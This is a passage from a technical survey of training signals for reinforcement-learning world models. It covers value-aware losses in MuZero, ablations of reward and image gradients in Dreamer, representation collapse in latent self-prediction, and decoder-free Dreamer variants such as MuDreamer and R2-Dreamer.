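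The bound covers a single policy, but guaranteeing optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies. To narrow that gap, Grimm and colleagues stored past policies with their value functions and added a loss that trained MuZero's model on them too. The median score across 57 Atari games improved slightly. This suggests that training on a wider set of policies improves the model, but they measured only scores in the training games.

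### Value-aware losses

MuZero's loss belongs to a wider family. In 2017 Amir-massoud Farahmand and colleagues proposed value-aware model learning, which penalises a model for the error that its predictions cause in a value estimate. A 2018 version uses the agent's current value function $V$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[V(\hat x')] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[V(x')]\,\big|^2$$

where $\hat x'$ is a next state predicted by the model and $x'$ is a real one. MuZero instead compares the predicted value with a target computed from real rewards and a later value estimate, and uses the same error to train the value function.

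The simple version often worked poorly in practice. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) tested it on a pendulum with a small neural network as the model. The loss converged for the first value function but diverged once that function changed. The model's predictions gave the right value but lay outside the states the pendulum could reach. The value function had never trained on such states, so its estimates there were arbitrary and the match disappeared at the next update.

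Their remedy, VaGraM, compares the predicted state with the real one after all, but weights each coordinate $j$ by how strongly it affects value:

$$\sum_j \Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial x'_j}\Big)^2 \big(\hat x'_j - x'_j\big)^2$$

An error of 0.1 adds 1 to the loss in a coordinate where the slope of the value function is 10, but only 0.0001 where the slope is 0.1. The loss still penalises errors in every coordinate with a nonzero slope, which prevents the model from predicting an unrelated state with the same value.

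Another solution is to predict latent states. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) attributes earlier failures of the 2018 loss largely to models that predicted the environment's state directly. With a learned latent state and an extra loss for predicting future latent states, models trained with the 2018 loss learned stably and performed about as well as those trained with MuZero's loss in deterministic environments.

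*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a separate problem, which is that randomness can give a correct model a higher loss than a wrong one. Suppose the next state is worth 1 or −1 with equal chance. A correct random model draws its own sample, which disagrees with the real outcome half the time. The squared error is then 4, so the average loss is 2. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has the wrong average, but its squared errors are 0.25 and 2.25, so its average loss is only 1.25. Subtracting the variance of the model's predicted values from the loss fixes this, which lowers the correct model's loss to 1 and leaves the other's at 1.25.

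The original MuZero avoids this bias because its dynamics function is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under continuity conditions, a deterministic model can predict the correct average value one step ahead even in a random environment. In the example, such a model would predict a state worth 0, although no such state occurs. Their correction for random models clearly improved a MuZero-style loss on simulated humanoid tasks but made less difference on simulated dog tasks.

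### The case for modelling only what affects value

The argument for training a model on value is that planning needs only values and a model has limited capacity, so the model should represent only what affects value.

Under the conditions of proper value equivalence, which include a fixed reward, a model that gives every deterministic policy its correct value is sufficient to find the best one. If the reward changes, the policies' values change too, and a model that was correct for the old values may be useless for planning. Accuracy in other respects can also be a poor guide to performance. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that a model's prediction error is often uncorrelated with how well an agent can act using it.

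Whether a model's capacity is limited depends on the environment and the network. Grimm and colleagues (2020) compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict state transitions as accurately as possible on three small tasks: walking through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. The value-equivalent models did better, especially when the models had the least capacity.

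The 2022 experiments by Voelcker and colleagues show the same dependence in a harder task, making a simulated one-legged robot hop forward. With the standard network, VaGraM and ordinary state prediction performed equally well. With smaller networks, ordinary prediction failed, and with the smallest it couldn't keep the robot upright, while VaGraM's performance fell only slightly. Adding five irrelevant variables to the robot's observations made no difference to either method, but with 15, VaGraM did much better than ordinary prediction. With 20, neither method kept the robot upright consistently, because the value function could no longer separate relevant from irrelevant variables.

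Larger networks weaken the argument for value-aware losses but do not remove it. In the *λ-models* experiments, these losses gave a clear advantage over latent prediction alone only on the hardest of three control tasks, making a simulated humanoid run. With smaller networks, the MuZero loss also helped on easier tasks. The value-aware losses did no harm in the deterministic environments, so the evidence for adding a value signal is stronger than the evidence for removing other training signals.

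The conclusion also depends on the rewards staying the same. A model with limited capacity must leave something out, but information that has not yet affected value could matter if the rewards change.

### A coin of two colours

A simple game shows how training on reward prediction can fail to preserve information in the latent state. A coin is red or blue with equal chance, and the agent can see which. Choosing "go" gives a reward of 1 whatever the colour, and choosing "stay" gives 0. An encoder can map both colours to the same latent state and still let the model predict the reward of every action sequence exactly. The merged state is also enough to find the best policy, which is always to go.

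Now the rules change, and "go" pays 1 for blue and −1 for red. An agent with the merged state has to treat both coins alike. If it always goes, it earns

$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times (-1) = 0$$

on average, and if it always stays it also earns 0. Choosing at random between the two doesn't help. An agent whose latent state kept the colour can go for blue and stay for red, which earns $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 0.5$.

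Training a new reward head on the merged state cannot recover the difference, because the head receives the same input for both coins. The encoder has to change. Gradients from the new reward can separate the colours if they reach the encoder, because the head predicts 0 from the merged state when the observed reward is 1 or −1. A zero-shot test includes no such training, so the colours stay merged.

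An encoder would save little capacity by representing these coins identically, because their colour takes only one bit. Value prediction allows the encoder to discard the colour but doesn't require it to, so the encoder may keep the colour by accident. Training with an image decoder would directly penalise discarding the colour, but only in proportion to the coin's size and contrast on the screen.

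### When rewards are rare

When rewards are sparse, adding value prediction to reward prediction does not help at first. Until the agent receives its first reward, every reward in the value target is zero, so a value estimate of zero fits everything the agent has seen. The policy target also carries little information. If all actions seem equally valuable, MuZero's search mostly follows the existing policy, and MuZero then trains the policy to match that search.

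The first coin the agent finds changes the value targets for the ten positions before it. Once the value estimate has learned from those targets, it changes the targets for earlier positions, and so on backwards. The signal spreads only along routes the agent has recorded, and only after the agent has found a coin by some other means.

MuZero's Atari results are consistent with this weakness. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that it scored zero on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two games with rare rewards, where human testers scored 4,753 and 6,464. A poor representation could explain the zeros, but so could a failure to find the rewards in the first place. Ape-X and R2D2, two agents that learn values without a world model or a decoder, scored 2,500 and 2,061 on Montezuma's Revenge.

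Later agents often add latent prediction to MuZero's losses. Voelcker and colleagues (2025) explain that this lets the model learn meaningful transitions before its value estimates are accurate, which helps when rewards are sparse. Their training was stable with the 2018 value-aware loss alone, but on the humanoid tasks they also needed latent prediction to achieve more than trivial performance.

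### Many value functions

Defenders of value-based training can reply that a model rarely has to predict just one quantity. Grimm and colleagues (2020) suggest that MuZero performs well partly because its training covers many policies and many functions. Its policy changes throughout training, and it predicts a probability for each action. In Atari, it also represents a value as a distribution over 601 bins, each of which they count as a separate function.

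The policy that generates the training data can make an encoder keep information that the reward ignores. In the original coin game, suppose the data came from a player who went only for red coins. That player's value is 1 when the coin is red and 0 when it is blue, so an encoder trained to predict it would have to keep the colour. But MuZero's data come from its own search, and nothing in the original reward leads that search to treat the colours differently. The 601 bins do not help either, because if both coins have the same distribution of returns, all 601 outputs are the same for both.

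Training on several different rewards is a more reliable source of variety. The Predictron, a forerunner of MuZero, learned value functions for several pseudo-rewards, which are quantities a designer chooses for the model to predict as if they were rewards. A pseudo-reward for touching a red coin would make the coin's colour necessary for prediction from the start, but the designer would have to think of including that pseudo-reward.

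At the far end of this range is a family that contains every function whose value changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance between states. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2018 result for this family: the worst squared value error equals

$$C^2\, W_1(p,\hat p)^2$$

where the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn the model's distribution of next states into the real one. If red and blue coins lie a distance $d$ apart and the model always predicts red, half the probability has to move by $d$. The worst squared error is then $C^2d^2/4$, and it reaches zero only when the model predicts both colours with the correct chances.

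For such a broad family, value prediction constrains the model as fully as next-state prediction does. The model must then represent the coin's colour, but it can no longer ignore irrelevant detail. If the state includes the torches, the model must predict their flicker too.

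## Experiments that remove one signal at a time

Theory can show what information a training signal lets an encoder discard, but not how much discarding it matters to a working agent. A direct test is to block one signal, retrain the agent and compare scores. Dreamer's developers have published such a test for each of the agent's first three versions.

### Reward alone, pixels or contrast

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, trained the first Dreamer in three ways on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five runs per task. In one version, the world model learned to predict only rewards. Another also reconstructed the image. The last replaced reconstruction with a contrastive loss, which trains the model so that each latent state matches its own image better than it matches other images. For a state $s_t$ and its image $o_t$, training maximises

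$$\ln q(s_t \mid o_t) - \ln \sum_{o'} q(s_t \mid o')$$

where $q$ is a network's estimate of how probable the state is given an image, and the sum runs over the images in the training batch. Dreamer trained on batches of 50 sequences with 50 images each. If the latent state collapsed to a constant, all 2,500 images would predict it equally well, and the expression would equal $-\ln 2{,}500$, or about −7.8. If only the right image predicts the state, the expression reaches its maximum of 0. The loss therefore works against collapse without a decoder. But once a state singles out its own image from the other 2,499, recording further detail brings no gain.

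Dreamer performed best on most tasks when trained with reconstruction. This version averaged 823 points out of a possible 1,000 after 5 million steps, while D4PG, a strong agent without a world model, averaged 786 after 100 million. The contrastive version solved about half of the tasks. Reward prediction alone was not sufficient. Hafner and colleagues suggest that this version may have needed more experience, and they expect reward prediction to be sufficient with a large and diverse enough dataset.

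All three versions predicted reward, so the comparison measures what an image signal adds to a reward signal and does not test an encoder trained without reward. The reward-only version was also a poor approximation of MuZero, because its encoder was trained without the value and policy errors that MuZero uses.

### DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games

Hafner and colleagues tested both signals in DreamerV2, training a separate agent on each of 55 Atari games for 200 million frames. One version used a stop-gradient to block the image error from changing the latent state, and another blocked the reward error in the same way. Every version kept its decoder and reward head.

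To compare games with different scoring systems, the researchers rescaled each score so that random play counts as 0 and a professional human gamer as 1. In Breakout, for example, random play scores 2 and the gamer scores 30, so 16 points becomes 0.5. The gamer median is the median of these rescaled scores across the 55 games. The clipped record mean instead sets the human world record to 1, caps each score at 1, and averages over all games. Two scores within 5% of each other count as a tie.

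| Version | Better / worse / tied | Gamer median | Clipped record mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gradients | | 1.64 | 0.25 |
| No reward gradients | 15 / 22 / 18 | 1.68 | 0.24 |
| No image gradients | 3 / 51 / 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

These agents were a slightly earlier version of DreamerV2, whose final version reached a median of 2.15. The researchers also list a gamer mean, but it is 11.33 for both the baseline and the final agent, although all their other scores differ. This may be a copying error, so the gamer mean is not a safe basis for comparison.

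Without image gradients, the agent played barely better than random in half of the games. The only signals left to train its latent state were the errors in predicting the immediate reward and the end of the game, and the KL term, which favours states that are easy to predict. With so little opposing the KL term, the state may have come close to collapse, though only a probe could confirm this.

The result shows that DreamerV2 needs the image signal, but not that every Atari agent does. MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero that reruns its search on old recordings to get fresh training targets, reached a median score of 7.31 with the same number of frames and no image signal. Its encoder was trained on value and policy targets as well as rewards, so it had much more to learn from than DreamerV2's encoder did without image gradients.

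Blocking the reward gradients had little effect on the overall scores, so an encoder trained without any reward error evidently kept enough information for a reward head, an actor and a critic to learn from. Reconstruction could instead have filled the state with scenery and left out small objects that matter for the score.

### DreamerV3 on 14 tasks

In the DreamerV3 paper, Hafner and colleagues repeated the test on 14 varied tasks, blocking either the reconstruction gradients or both the reward and value gradients. The agent's critic also learns from recorded sequences, and both value errors and reward errors can shape the latent state.

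The agent's performance again depended mainly on reconstruction. But in an earlier version of the paper, Hafner and colleagues add that reward and value gradients further improved performance on some tasks. In the DreamerV2 paper, the researchers had emphasised the games where performance improved without reward gradients.

One possible reason for the difference is that DreamerV3's reward signal is stronger. Suppose a coin worth one point appears at random in one frame out of a hundred. DreamerV2 squashes the reward with a tanh function, which turns 1 into 0.76, and uses half the squared error as its loss. By recording whether there is a coin, the encoder can lower this loss by at most

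$$\tfrac12 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.76^2 \approx 0.003$$

per frame on average. DreamerV3 instead predicts a probability for each of a set of reward bins. The same information then lowers the loss by up to

$$-0.01\ln 0.01 - 0.99\ln 0.99 \approx 0.056$$

which is about twenty times as much. DreamerV3 also adds the value signal, and because the experiment blocked reward and value together, it cannot show which of them helped. The reward signal may matter differently again in an agent with no decoder, such as Dreamer-CDP, on which researchers later ran their own reward-gradient test.

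*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) compares two copies of a pretrained reproduction of Dreamer 4 after 30,000 further training steps, one with reward gradients flowing into the dynamics model and one without any reward training. On held-out data from the 200 pretraining tasks, their reconstruction quality differed by only 0.01 decibels, or roughly 0.2% in squared pixel error, so reward gradients did not noticeably damage the model's images. But a one-pixel ball could vanish without changing this average much, and the comparison does not measure how well an agent acts.

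### Does the Atari result show better generalisation?

Hafner and colleagues based their remark about "unseen situations" on the games in which DreamerV2 improved without reward gradients. Their reasoning is somewhat plausible even within a single game. As an agent improves, it reaches new screens, where a latent state tuned to the first few rewards might serve it badly. A state trained on images alone would not have that bias, so the agent's score would rise.

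However, each agent was trained and scored on the same game, so the experiment did not test generalisation separately. A higher score could come from handling new screens better or from learning better on familiar ones.

The counts do not support the remark either, since scores fell in 22 games and rose in 15. Citing the 15 as evidence of better generalisation would require a reason to discount the 22, which by the same logic would suggest worse generalisation. The two summary measures also moved in opposite directions, with the median rising by 0.04 and the clipped record mean falling by 0.01.

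The 15 to 22 split for reward gradients could be due to chance. If these gradients made no difference, each of the 37 untied games would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three. The 3 to 51 split for image gradients would almost never occur by chance.

The number of ties is also unsurprising. In the same paper's tests of discrete codes and KL balancing, the curves average two runs per game. If the gradient test also used two, and scores typically vary by 10% from run to run, two identical agents would tie (differ by less than 5%) in about 21 of the 55 games. Each would win about 17 of the rest. The actual result was 18 ties, 15 wins and 22 losses.

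Hafner and colleagues also removed layer normalisation, a technique for keeping a network's internal values in a steady range, from DreamerV2. The median went from 1.64 to 1.66 and the clipped record mean stayed at 0.25. Scores rose in about as many games as they fell. These results are not evidence that networks without layer normalisation generalise better to unseen situations.

Even if some of the gains were real, the balance between the losses could explain them. DreamerV2 gives each pixel the same weight in the loss as the entire reward. In the coin example, the encoder can lower the reward loss by at most 0.003 per frame, while a single misdrawn pixel with a contrast of 0.3 adds 0.045 to the image loss. Stopping the reward gradient therefore removes very little in games like this. When rewards are large and frequent, the encoder may have to divide its capacity between the two losses,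 and removing one would leave more capacity for the other. That could raise or lower the score without changing how the agent handles new situations.

Ma and colleagues argue that predicting observations prevents the loss of information and that predicting rewards directs the representation towards the task. Their robot agents learned faster with a higher weight on reward prediction. The DreamerV2 experiment compared only weights of 1 and 0, so it does not show how a state shaped strongly by reward would perform in a new situation. The agent without image gradients had such a state, but it failed in the games it trained on, so it had no useful skill to generalise.

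Even when a stop-gradient keeps reward gradients out of the encoder, past rewards still affect the latent state, because DreamerV2's policy seeks rewards and the images it collects train the encoder. If a wing of the maze has no coins, the agent may seldom go there, and the encoder, with few images of that wing to train on, can represent it poorly.

Hafner and colleagues conclude more modestly in their closing discussion that DreamerV2's performance does not depend on whether its representations learn to predict rewards. The results support this for average performance on Atari. The results also make the remark about generalisation a reasonable hypothesis, since an encoder that does not need to learn from reward-prediction errors could in principle serve several tasks, but they provide almost no evidence for it.

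To test the remark, researchers would have to train agents with and without reward gradients on the same recordings, then compare them on held-out levels or new rewards. Using the same recordings would rule out differences in exploration. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) comes close to part of this design. Its Dreamer agents explore without task rewards, and a reward predictor learns from the latent state without changing it, which allows a zero-shot test of control. But when the task reward starts training the world model, the agents also start collecting data for that task, so the effect of the reward gradient can't be separated from the effect of the new data. The paper mainly compares reconstruction with two decoder-free methods, and it cautions that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the losses either.

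### Why the results cannot rank Dreamer against MuZero

Removing image gradients from DreamerV2 does not make it a version of MuZero, so the experiment does not show that pixels are the better training signal. Comparing the published scores of the two families does not settle the question either, because the agents differ in too many other ways.

| Agent | Signals that shape the latent state | Choice of action | Frames per game | Accelerator-days | Gamer median |
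|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 | image, reward, end of game, KL | policy network | 200 million | 10 | 215% |
| DreamerV3 | the same, plus value | policy network | 200 million | 7.7 | 830% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | reward, value, policy | tree search | 200 million | 80 | 731% |
| MuZero | reward, value, policy | tree search | 20 billion | 80 | 2,041% |

The medians are not exactly comparable. DreamerV2's covers 55 games, and the others cover 57. The Dreamer agents also played with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the chosen one, whereas Hafner and colleagues describe MuZero's Atari games as deterministic. The accelerators also differ.

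Still, scores vary widely within each family. DreamerV3 scored almost four times as high as DreamerV2 with largely the same training signals. MuZero used the same three signals as MuZero Reanalyze but a hundred times as many frames, and scored almost three times as high. Both differences are much larger than the one between DreamerV3 and MuZero Reanalyze, so something other than the training signal could explain that difference.

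MuZero's encoder receives colour frames of 96 by 96 pixels, while DreamerV2's receives smaller, greyscale frames. Small objects may therefore be clearer in MuZero's input, before any training signal has had an effect. MuZero also trains more often on positions where its value estimates were far off, whereas Dreamer samples its recorded experience uniformly.

Search is especially hard to separate from the training signal in MuZero because the training targets depend on it. Removing search would therefore also change the errors that train the encoder. Once trained, MuZero still played Atari well when Schrittwieser and colleagues cut its search to a single simulation per move, so that the policy network alone chose the move. During training, however, more search led to much better results in Ms. Pac-Man.

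A fairer comparison would keep one agent's search, data and network fixed and change only its losses. The Dreamer experiments did this, and later experiments on Procgen did the same with MuZero by adding training signals to its usual three.

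## Predicting future latent states instead of pixels

A world model can also learn by predicting its own future encodings. The encoder turns the current image and the next image into vectors, and a predictor predicts the second vector from the first. Like reconstruction, this signal is available from the first frame and needs no rewards, but it doesn't weight an object by the number of pixels it covers.

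Because the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, training can reduce the error merely by making the target easier to predict.

### How a constant encoder gets a perfect score

For an encoder $f$, a predictor $g$, an observation $x_t$ and an action $a_t$, the simplest loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\lVert\, g(f(x_t), a_t) - f(x_{t+1}) \,\big\rVert^2$$

This loss allows complete collapse. If $f$ returns the same vector $c$ for every screen and $g$ returns $c$ for every action, the loss is zero.

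Training can go wrong before it reaches this extreme. If all the encodings shrink to a tenth of their size and the predictor adjusts, the loss falls by a factor of 100 even though the predictions are no better. Collapse can also be partial. The 50 numbers in a latent state might vary from screen to screen but always rise and fall together, so they hold only as much information as one number.

In DreamerV3, the decoder guards against collapse. An agent without one needs some other protection, and researchers have tried several.

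### Four remedies

One remedy is to compare each prediction with wrong answers, known as negatives, as the contrastive version of the first Dreamer did. *Dreaming V2* (Okada and Taniguchi, 2022) extended this to future states by training its agent to predict latent states up to three steps ahead and match each one to the right image from all the images in the batch. An encoder that gives the same output for every image cannot do this.

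Contrastive learning often needs large batches, and it rewards any feature that distinguishes images. If a video of traffic plays behind a robot, the cars may distinguish one frame from another as well as the robot does. Deng, Jang and Ahn (2021) make this criticism of an earlier contrastive agent in *DreamerPro*. Their agent sorts images into 2,500 clusters and predicts each image's cluster from the latent state. An algorithm spreads the images evenly over the clusters, so an encoder that gives every image the same output predicts badly.

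A second remedy changes how the error travels. A stop-gradient on $f(x_{t+1})$ lets the error improve the prediction but not simplify the target. Many agents also compute the target with a separate, slow-moving copy of the encoder. In *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020), the copy's weights $\bar\phi$ are a moving average of the trained encoder's weights $\phi$:

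$$\bar\phi \leftarrow \tau\bar\phi + (1-\tau)\phi$$

With $\tau = 0.99$, for example, each update moves the copy 1% of the way towards the trained encoder. A constant encoder would still have zero loss, so the protection against collapse must come from the training dynamics.

Redundancy reduction instead changes the loss so that a constant encoder scores badly. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, compare the encoder's output for an image with a linear projection of the latent state at the same moment. They standardise every feature over a batch of 1,024 moments and compute the correlation $C_{ij}$ between feature $i$ of the projection and feature $j$ of the encoding. The loss is

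$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + 0.0005 \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

If an encoding has 1,000 features and all of them are constant, every correlation is zero and the loss is 1,000. If the features vary but are identical to one another, every correlation is 1 and the loss is about 500. The loss reaches zero only when the latent state predicts each feature perfectly and different features are uncorrelated. This term applies only to the current image, so R2-Dreamer still relies on DreamerV3's KL terms to predict the future.

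The last remedy is to predict something that the encoder cannot make easier to predict. Burchi and Timofte (2024), in *MuDreamer*, train their agent to use the previous latent state and the encoding of the new image to predict which action it has just taken. In the maze game, this encourages the encoder to record the character's position, which the action changed. It does not encourage the encoder to record the torches, or the ghost if the ghost ignores the player. MuDreamer also predicts reward and value, which depend on the ghost.

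Even with these extra targets, the encoder's features collapsed to constants on some tasks until Burchi and Timofte added batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its mean and spread over a batch. Without it, the average score on 20 control-suite tasks fell from 784.7 to 689.5.

### Why the predictor must learn faster than the encoder

A stop-gradient prevents collapse only if the predictor keeps up with the encoder. The smallest possible example shows why. Let each observation be a single number $x$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the next observation $x'$ have a correlation of 0.9 with it. The encoder multiplies observations by $w$, and the predictor multiplies encodings by $p$. The average loss is

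$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p\,w\,x - w\,x')^2\big] = w^2\,(p^2 - 1.8\,p + 1)$$

The best predictor is $p = 0.9$, which leaves a loss of $0.19\,w^2$. If the gradient also flows through the target, training can reduce this loss by shrinking the encoder's weight $w$. The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is $0.38\,w$, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight shrinks by 3.8% per step. After 100 steps, 2% of it is left.

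With a stop-gradient on the target, the slope becomes

$$2\,p\,w\,(p - 0.9)$$

which is zero when $p = 0.9$, so $w$ stays where it is. But if the predictor lags behind at $p = 1$, the slope is $0.2\,w$, and after 100 steps the weight has shrunk to 13% of its original size.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version for linear encoders. Let $\Phi$ be the encoder's matrix, $P$ the predictor's, $y$ the state that follows $x$, and $e = P^\top\Phi^\top x - \Phi^\top y$ the prediction error. When $P$ is the best predictor for the current encoder, the errors are uncorrelated with the encodings, so $\Phi^\top\mathbb{E}[x e^\top] = 0$. With a stop-gradient, the encoder moves in the direction $-\mathbb{E}[x e^\top]P^\top$. Therefore

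$$\Phi^\top \dot\Phi = -\,\Phi^\top\,\mathbb{E}[x e^\top]\,P^\top = 0$$

and $\Phi^\top\Phi$ never changes. This matrix records the length of each feature vector and the angles between them. The features can rotate together during training, but they cannot shrink to zero or merge into one if they started out different.

Tang and colleagues checked both conditions on 100 small random environments. When they removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the best predictor, the features began to line up. The proof assumes infinitely small training steps, and with ordinary steps the features partially collapsed even when both conditions held.

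Larger networks behave similarly. In *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024), Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents to control simulated bodies from joint positions and velocities. They measured the rank of the latent states, the number of independent directions in which the states vary, which started at 50. When gradients flowed through the target, the rank and the agents' scores both fell sharply. Stop-gradient targets preserved both much better. In small grid worlds, the rank also fell with a plain stop-gradient, and only the slow-moving copy maintained it. Their theory does not explain that difference.

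### What latent prediction keeps

A latent state that avoids collapse may still contain nothing useful. Tang and colleagues show that when transitions are symmetric, meaning that the agent is as likely to move from A to B as from B to A, training with linear latent prediction increases a quantity that is largest when the features span the leading eigenvectors of the transition matrix. These eigenvectors are the patterns that persist, or otherwise change predictably, from one step to the next. Patterns with eigenvalues close to 1 or −1 are highly predictable, while the previous step does not help to predict those with an eigenvalue of 0.

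A maze with two rooms and one torch illustrates this. The character stays in its current room with probability 0.95 at each step, and the torch flickers at random. The transition matrix for the four combinations of room and torch state has eigenvalues of 1 for a feature that never varies, 0.9 for the room, and 0 for the other two features, including the torch. Training increases the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the features the encoder uses. If the encoder has space for two features, the constant and the room give $1 + 0.81 = 1.81$, while the constant and the torch give only 1. The encoder therefore tends to keep the room.

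If the torch instead alternates between on and off at every step, its eigenvalue is −1. The constant and the torch then give a total of 2, so the torch displaces the room. Latent prediction filters out unpredictable detail, but it has no way to filter out predictable detail that is irrelevant.

This tendency does not guarantee the best features. Tang and colleagues give a two-state example in which training gets stuck before reaching the leading eigenvector. Symmetry is also a strong assumption. For example, a character may be able to pick up a coin but not put it back. Without symmetry, the features can get worse during training. Adding a second representation that predicts backwards in time replaces the symmetry assumption with a weaker one.

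Ni and colleagues ask what a latent state must contain to count as self-predictive. They require that the latent state $z$ and an action $a$ be enough to predict the expected reward, and also to predict the distribution of the next latent state $z'$ as accurately as the full history of observations would allow. A state that meets both conditions is sufficient for finding the best policy. A state that can predict both the reward and the next observation also meets these conditions, but a state that meets them cannot always predict the next observation.

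They also prove that a separate reward head can be unnecessary. If a latent state predicts the next latent state and gives the correct optimal value $Q$ of each action, then the reward follows by subtraction:

$$R(z,a) = Q(z,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z'}\big[\max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big]$$

In the two-coloured coin example, as long as "go" gives a reward of 1 for either colour, a latent state that merges red and blue is self-predictive, because it predicts both the reward and the next merged state perfectly. These conditions therefore don't require the latent state to keep the colour, but training might still preserve it. If the coin stays on the screen for many frames before the agent chooses, its colour is almost perfectly predictable, and the eigenvector result suggests that the encoder will tend to keep it. Whether it does depends on how training goes and on the latent state's capacity.

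### When it works better than reconstruction

Whether latent prediction or reconstruction works better depends partly on which other signals train the encoder. In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) analyse both in linear models, alone and combined with the value errors that most agents learn from. They conclude that latent prediction helps when added to value learning, while reconstruction can provide more useful features when it is the only signal.

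This fits how the two losses work. Reconstruction has a target that the encoder cannot change, so it can train a latent state without another loss. Latent prediction spreads and organises information the encoder already records. For example, value errors can make the encoder record a coin, and latent prediction can then train it to represent where the coin will be next.

Ni and colleagues found that predicting latent states worked better than predicting observations when inputs were noisy, but worse when rewards were rare. In the noise experiments, they gave agents between 16 and 256 extra inputs of random noise. As the noise increased, agents that predicted the next observation deteriorated much faster than agents that predicted the next latent state. Agents trained only on value did worst, which surprised the researchers because nothing required those agents to model the noise. On 20 grid-world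 tasks that gave a reward only on success, latent prediction beat value learning alone, but predicting observations worked better still. The observations in these tasks were clean and the worlds deterministic, so every detail was predictable. None of the experiments used camera images.

The benefit also varies between tasks within a benchmark. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) added latent prediction to an agent without a world model and found it crucial in some environments and harmful in others.

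### Decoder-free Dreamers and moving backgrounds

Dreamer is a good test case for predicting latent states instead of pixels, because researchers can remove its decoder and keep most of the rest of the model. The decoder-free agents that followed performed best in settings where reconstruction worked poorly.

DreamerPro, from 2021, matched or beat Dreamer on six control-suite tasks with plain backgrounds. When driving videos replaced the backgrounds, Dreamer failed on all six. It scored 35 on Walker Run, compared with 394 for DreamerPro, and 10 on Finger Spin, compared with 826. Deng and colleagues had multiplied the reward loss by 1,000 for every agent in this setting, so extra weight on reward was not enough to make Dreamer's reconstruction objective work here, although it had helped in the experiments by Ma and colleagues.

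DreamingV2 did best on images of three-dimensional scenes. In a task where a robot arm lifts an object, it scored 327 on average, compared with 165 for DreamerV2. In one where the arm opens a door, the scores were 383 and 190. Okada and Taniguchi found that DreamerV2's reconstructions sometimes left out small objects that the task required. But DreamerV2 did better on simple two-dimensional walking and running tasks. Okada and Taniguchi suggest that contrastive learning fails to capture the robot's velocity in these tasks because the camera follows the robot.

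MuDreamer (2024) had the highest average on 20 tasks with driving videos, with different videos used for training and testing. The table gives some of Burchi and Timofte's results, from three runs per task.

| Task, with driving videos | Random play | DreamerV3 | DreamerPro | MuDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup Catch | 31.5 | 27.9 | 437.5 | 904.5 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 67.4 | 145.7 | 689.2 | 794.4 |
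| Cartpole Swingup, sparse reward | 0.0 | 0.3 | 17.8 | 0.0 |
| Cheetah Run | 6.7 | 94.3 | 380.7 | 318.1 |
| Hopper Stand | 1.9 | 3.0 | 296.5 | 5.4 |
| Mean of 20 tasks | 47.9 | 83.6 | 445.2 | 517.0 |

In Cup Catch, the agent has to swing a small ball into a cup. DreamerV3 did no better than random play, while MuDreamer nearly solved the task. Burchi and Timofte trained a decoder behind a stop-gradient to see what the latent states contained. From MuDreamer's states, it reconstructed the robot's body on a blurred background, whereas DreamerV3's decoder reconstructed the background but not the body.

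Because MuDreamer relies on reward and value, it learned nothing in the sparse version of Cartpole Swingup and almost nothing in Hopper Stand. On plain backgrounds, removing both the value and the action targets reduced its average score from 784.7 to 505.4, so these targets replaced much of the training signal that the decoder had provided.

### R2-Dreamer and very small objects

Besides ignoring moving backgrounds, an encoder has to retain small objects that matter to the task. To test this for R2-Dreamer, released in March 2026, Morihira and colleagues shrank the important objects in five control-suite tasks. They reduced the ball in Cup Catch to one-twelfth of its normal size, the pole in Cartpole Swingup to one-twentieth of its width, and the target in Reacher to one-third of its size.

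R2-Dreamer did much better on these tasks than DreamerV3, DreamerPro and the other agents in the comparison. On the 20 standard control tasks and 50 Meta-World tasks, it was about as good as the best of them. Its advantage appeared when objects were smaller, as one would expect if reconstruction works poorly for objects that cover few pixels, which Hafner and colleagues suspected was the problem in Video Pinball. Morihira and colleagues compared their own implementation of R2-Dreamer with the official DreamerV3 code, so some of the difference could come from the implementation.

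Earlier decoder-free agents shift the training images at random by a few pixels to prevent collapse, which can destroy the evidence of an object only a few pixels wide. Without these shifts, DreamerPro performed almost as badly as a Dreamer with no visual training signal. R2-Dreamer worked without them, and adding them helped it only marginally on the standard tasks and clearly hurt it on the tasks with tiny objects.

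R2-Dreamer took 4.4 hours to train per million steps, compared with 7.0 for the same program with a decoder. Morihira and colleagues suggest that it might cope with moving backgrounds, but they did not test this. A loss that rewards many uncorrelated features could also encourage the encoder to record the background.

### Dreamer-CDP on Crafter

Crafter has a more varied world and rarer rewards than control tasks, which show a few objects and usually give frequent rewards. Earlier decoder-free agents did badly on Crafter, but *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, March 2026) used a direct form of latent prediction to close the gap with decoder-based agents.

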